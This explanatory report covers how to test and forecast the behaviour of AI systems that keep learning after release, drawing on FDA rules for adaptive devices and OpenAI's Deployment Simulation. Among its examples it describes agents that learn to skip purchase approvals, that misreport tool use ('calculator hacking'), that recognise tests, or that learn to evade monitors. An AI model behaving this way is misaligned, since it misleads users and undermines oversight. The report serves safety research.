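Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. Chaotic systems, such as the weather, violate this condition. A small difference $d_0$ between two starting states grows roughly as

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is positive. Suppose that two office agents differ only in one email, that this makes their behavior differ by 0.1%, and that the difference doubles every week. It would reach about 10% in less than seven weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

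The other obstacle is that the map of possible profiles can miss an attractor, which is a pattern that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a valley. A system can have several attractors, and tests that begin from the starting points of one won't reveal the others. The office agent, for example, might have two. In one, its notes include an instruction to get approval, and each approved order adds another example of doing so. In the other, an early shortcut goes unpunished and the agent comes to recommend it in its notes. Even if every copy in a sandbox settled into the first pattern, the second could still exist.

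A system may have either obstacle, both or neither. One pair of diverging histories is enough to reveal sensitivity, and one unexpected outcome to reveal another attractor, but no finite number of good histories can rule out either. An attacker can search for the rare inputs that push a system towards another attractor.

Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in deployed agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them plausible and argue that developers can reduce them through design. One option is an update rule that brings different states closer together. If each update reduces a difference to 90% of its previous size, less than 1% remains after 44 updates. Such a system would be easier to forecast, but it would also gradually lose the effect of old experience, and the office agent's employer wants an agent that remembers. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates,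 or pause or undo its learning when forecasts become unreliable. These measures would also make the system somewhat less useful, and the researchers acknowledge that developers may not adopt them voluntarily.

### Objections to trajectory testing

One objection is that any general-purpose learning system may be chaotic or have many attractors, in which case sandbox results would be falsely reassuring. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that researchers can start with the memory and skill systems already in use. That is reasonable, though they are conceding that the method may fail.

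Before release, developers already red-team models and fine-tune test versions to explore what a model might become, but these methods do not use information about what a particular system experiences after release. A developer trying to make a model misbehave in January cannot know that one customer's agent will spend March in an office where nobody enforces approvals.

A third suggestion, borrowed from traditional research on online learning, is to test the system fully after every step. This works for a model that learns a few well-defined tasks, but if 10,000 firms each had an agent that learned daily, it would require 10,000 full evaluations a day. That workload is a strong argument for forecasting, which would let testers concentrate on the agents most likely to have changed.

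Some people also argue that testing agents in advance is already impossible, because users can connect a model to new tools and other models in ways no developer anticipated. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that such agents need trajectory testing, among other things. This is their least convincing reply, since people designing a sandbox would have just as much trouble anticipating a user's unusual setup.

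### Measuring how fast a system learns

A safety test could also measure learning speed directly. François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it received. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization he co-founded, applies this idea to unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

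Measuring how fast a model learns would help evaluators estimate how long a safety test result stays valid. Suppose two models both score 35% at release, against the 50% threshold. In a sandbox, one gains a percentage point for every ten relevant tasks it practices, and the other gains a point for every task. If progress stays steady, the first will reach the threshold after 150 tasks and the second after 15. At five tasks a day, that is 30 days for the first model and three for the second.

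The estimate would not cover a sudden jump in ability from a skill that a user supplies, so developers would still need to test with strong skills. How fast a system learns games may also be a poor guide to how fast it learns cyberattacks, so testers would do better to measure learning on tasks close to the danger that concerns them.

Testers can't judge a system's conduct from its learning speed alone, since a fast learner can pick up good habits as quickly as bad ones. But they could also measure how quickly its conduct changes. For an office agent, they could count how many unpunished shortcuts it has to experience before it starts skipping approvals on its own, and how many corrections it then takes to make it stop.

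## Systems in use and expert forecasts of how later ones will learn

Before chatbots had memories, medical regulators faced the problem of retesting a product that learns. Most of the products they oversee are specialized models, like the tumor classifier, so their experience suggests how much a narrow task reduces the problem.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, and adaptive ones, which can change as they learn from use, according to *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*. A locked algorithm is therefore a frozen system. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA has acknowledged it did not design its traditional rules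 for adaptive AI.

Its answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it first described in 2019. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a nonbinding guidance document that the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
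- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such change, an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears). It also had to do no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients, and no test patients could appear in the training data.

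The manufacturer decides on such an update, so it is a new release rather than deployment-time learning. A plan does not cover new uses of the device, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes it as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Even planned updates seem to be rare. More than 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorization by June 2026, and *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that devices on the market are generally locked. An earlier count, cited in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), found reported updates with new data for only 2% of devices. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions.

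A locked device can still lose accuracy when its patients or scanners change, which is the main reason to monitor devices after approval. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim's *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (2021) discussed the FDA's plans at an early stage, and *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* cites Vokinger's work from that year on the move from one-time approval to regulation over a device's whole life. Accident reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reported incidents with AI devices, which found that the reporting system cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy because there is no single event to report. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* says the FDA may eventually require manufacturers to submit monitoring plans.

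### How a narrow task makes retesting possible

AEGIS, a system built by Afdideh and colleagues, shows how such monitoring could work. They trained a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained it ten times as more data came in. They tested every version on the same 4,067 patients, whose data they had not used for training. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723. When a later version scored 0.702, AEGIS sent it to clinicians for review because the drop was larger than the tolerance of 0.015. It approved the next version even though its score was slightly lower (0.697). After the researchers deliberately corrupted a large batch of data, another version scored 0.428, and AEGIS rejected it.

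AEGIS also raises a separate alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk, because rejecting a bad update does not help patients if the current version is failing. The alarm relies partly on comparing new patients' data with earlier data. With batches of at least 500 patients, this comparison detected every switch to a different hospital and raised no false alarms. However, it can only detect changes in the patients' data and would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease. The researchers chose their thresholds for illustration, so a hospital could not adopt them as they are.

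Most of this depends on the task being narrow. Every version does the same task, doctors can establish the right answers, and data from last year's patients is still a reasonable test. An office agent's most important task in June may not have existed in January, in which case no test from January would include it. A detector that compared the agent's new work with its old work would constantly raise alarms. The manufacturer also has to know in advance what will change. The European Union is considering similar plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they would cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

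Some of the approach could still carry over. A firm could let its office agent save notes about suppliers and house style but not about who may approve purchases. After each change, it could test the agent on a fixed set of purchase orders and compare the results with those from the first day. AEGIS also compares against the first version, which can reveal small losses that add up over many changes. But this would protect only the approval rule, and the firm would need another test for each other rule it cared about.

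### What general assistants remember

Major AI companies have gone further than device makers in letting products learn, though mostly through text. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, lists the main features:

| Feature | What it stores | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in ChatGPT and Claude | A profile of the user, based on past conversations | The profile enters the context when a new conversation starts |
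| Project files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Background and instructions for a coding agent | The agent loads them in every session |
| Agent Skills | Folders of instructions and other resources | The agent opens them when a task calls for them |
| Compaction | A summary of a long piece of work | The summary replaces the full record, so the agent can continue |

None of these features changes the weights. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database and reads it much as it would an attached file. Telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

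*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. Such frequent retraining can look like learning in use, but these updates too are new releases. Wilf-Townsend found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In mid-2026, Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described such models as something to prepare for. The experiments on memory and skills therefore apply directly to current products, while those on lasting weight changes mostly concern future ones.

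Forgetting and cost help explain why providers have held back. New learning tends to overwrite old learning, and researchers have tested methods that reduce this only at small scale. Knoche describes two designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope, whose largest versions had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Providers also save money by answering thousands of requests at once with the same weights, which they cannot do if every user has a different model. Patel estimates that a person with a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for computing, while a large company could generate enough requests to use its own set efficiently. Small adapters would reduce the cost but might not hold everything a firm wants its agent to learn.

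### Replaying real conversations before release

For models with fixed weights, OpenAI has developed a way to forecast misbehavior from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, Deployment Simulation:

1. Developers take a random sample of recent conversations with a current model, $Y$, and remove identifying information.
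2. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model, $X$, write the next answer.
3. They search these answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. They count how often each known kind occurs and use that rate as the forecast for $X$.
5. After release, they repeat the count on real conversations with $X$ to check the forecast.

If $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate of misbehavior $c$ in the replayed conversations and $r_c(X)$ is the rate after release, the forecast is simply

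$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y).$$

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They first tested whether the method could predict if each kind would become more or less common. For nine kinds, they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before.

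| Change in the real rate | Deployment Simulation correct | Usual test correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The 92% figure comes from only 13 changes. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to almost 100%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method got 84% of the larger changes right. Neither method did much better than guessing on small changes, but these are less likely to affect the decision to release a model.

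The method also predicts actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The hardest test was GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. But many rates had barely changed, and the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 that had changed at least 1.5-fold.

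The method's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which they expect they can reduce. The method was better at finding problems than at predicting how often they would occur. A replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first version to do it.

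Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of records from traditional tests.

### What a replay misses once a system has learned

A replayed conversation includes its earlier turns, so replaying it can detect some effects of in-context learning that a test with a clean prompt would miss. But the old model wrote the answers in those turns, and the new model adds only one. In preliminary experiments, generating several new turns did not improve the forecasts.

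The forecast describes the new model as it was before release. If an office agent writes a note in its fourth week that approval is optional, no earlier conversation can contain that note. New skills also change what users ask for. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. They also left business accounts, file attachments and coding agents out of their main data, which therefore contain little of the work an office agent would do.

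A separate experiment covered about 120,000 coding tasks done by agents inside OpenAI. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool use.

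A developer could adapt the method to a learning agent by replaying recent work every month, with the agent's current notes and skills included. This would work best if all customers shared one memory or one set of weights. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that handled 1,000 messages a day for one firm would take 200 days to reach that number, and it might have changed again by then.

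### Forecasts of when models will learn in use

Forecasts are weaker evidence than any of these measurements. Most come from essays that do not test their predictions, and some come from people whose companies would benefit if the forecasts were right. They still help identify what future products would have to show.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the optimists on timing. He said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Knoche expected methods like Titans to reach leading models fairly soon, and Chan thinks agents that keep learning may soon be in wide use. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, is more doubtful. He says a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and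 work out which problem it was solving, and that nobody has demonstrated this.

### Will text memories be enough?

A more important question for safety is whether agents will need to change their weights at all. HunterJay, the pseudonymous author of *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), expects text to be enough for most practical work. The agent would keep short memories in its context and longer documentation in files that it could search. Suppose that its context holds a million tokens, that a task needs half of them, and that it does ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories. It could then work for

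$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

before running out of room. By then, a better model might be available to inherit the memories and compress them.

HunterJay says current models are not very good at writing notes, but thinks developers could train them to improve. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a fresh copy would use those notes to attempt other tasks. The reward would depend on how well both the model and the copy did. This is a reasonable answer to the poor results for self-written skills, though HunterJay has not tested it.

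Patel disagrees, giving the example of students learning the saxophone. Each student tries to play for the first time, then leaves notes for the next, who has never played. However many students add to the notes, none will play well at the first attempt, because part of the skill has to build up through practice. The example is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, but less so for an office agent, which mostly needs facts and procedures that people already write down.

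*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who makes a stronger claim about a more ambitious kind of learning, the kind by which people invented new fields and then built further fields on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks that if they can, they must keep updating their weights, because a context window could not hold centuries of interrelated ideas that were entirely absent from training.

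These views are partly compatible, since text could be enough to run a purchasing department but not to found a new science. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives some support to each side. In its experiments, a written playbook helped with email tasks, but prompts alone usually fell short. That could change as models get better at using notes.

### Legible and bounded updates

Whether agents learn through text or weights matters because *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects the risks to be much worse if people cannot read what a system has learned and nothing limits how far it can change. A legible update is one that people can read. A bounded update cannot move the system far from the version that its developer tested. Both are matters of degree, and a system can have one property without the other:

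| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | A short list of notes that a supervisor approves | A library of notes and skills that keeps growing |
| **Not legible** | A small adapter with a strict limit on its strength | Months of unrestricted changes to all the weights |

Legible updates are useful partly because an agent may revise its own goals. Suppose an office agent is told to process orders quickly and to get approval for large ones. When these instructions conflict, it might decide that speed matters more and save that conclusion. A supervisor could find the conclusion more easily in a written note than in the agent's weights. If many agents share a memory, the conclusion could also spread to others.

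Readable memories also help with filtering, since a filter can check what the agent decided to keep as well as what it received. The post also suggests updating the weights only after a monitor has approved the agent's output, so that the agent never learns from rejected work. This could work even if nobody can read the updates, but the monitor would have to recognize bad output, and its verdicts would have to stay hidden from the agent, which might otherwise learn to evade the monitor.

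Experiments on memory suggest that being able to read an agent's notes gives less protection than the argument implies. In work by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent became much less likely to refuse requests for malicious code after saving notes about ordinary software problems. A supervisor could have read every note without finding anything alarming. Reading the notes is a good way to find an explicit bad rule, such as "approval is optional", but it cannot replace testing what the agent does with them.

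HunterJay's training method would penalize long memories, which could push models toward dense text notes that people struggle to understand. Text memories are also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could use them to start another with the same character and habits, without stealing any weights.

### Possible safety benefits

Learning in use could also make agents safer. If an agent's memories are in plain language, a monitor can read them as well as the agent's reasoning about the current task. Even memories that are not text might be easier to interpret than the rest of a model if each one corresponded to a particular document.

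Faster correction is another possible benefit. When an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could retrain it for similar cases instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. Encouragingly, Cursor corrected two bad habits in its coding model by changing how it calculated rewards. But the developer first has to notice the problem, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that a method that teaches skills well may not teach safe conduct equally well.

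An agent with a full record of its past actions could also explain them better. Current models may lose their earlier reasoning, or part of a long conversation, before anyone asks what they did. Better memory would prevent this loss, but the explanation would be useful only if the agent were honest.

### Rules for systems that keep changing

These forecasts lead to different advice for regulators. Patel argues that governments should not commit to detailed safety rules yet, because many proposals assume that a company finishes a model and then releases it. If governments want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release. Knoche is less worried about premature rules and thinks continual learning would probably strengthen the case for using policy to improve safety. He expects more emphasis on monitoring systems during use and limiting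 what they can learn.

Regular inspections make sense for a system that keeps changing, but it still needs an initial check, because a model that could help with a cyberattack on its first day would be dangerous long before a quarterly inspection. Inspections might also be too infrequent, since the simulated service agent that began giving unjustified refunds went from steady behavior to collapse within ten rounds.

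Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may know too little about AI to have noticed it, while the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Monitoring each customer's version could help, but it would expose private business to whoever does the monitoring.

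The riskiest systems might not be on the market. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, it is plausible that companies will keep agents with unbounded updates mostly for their own research and sell tested snapshots of them. But Patel expects pressure to release the best models, because a company that learns from its customers loses useful experience whenever it holds its best model back. If companies keep these agents to themselves, inspectors who examine only the products on sale will miss the systems that change the most.
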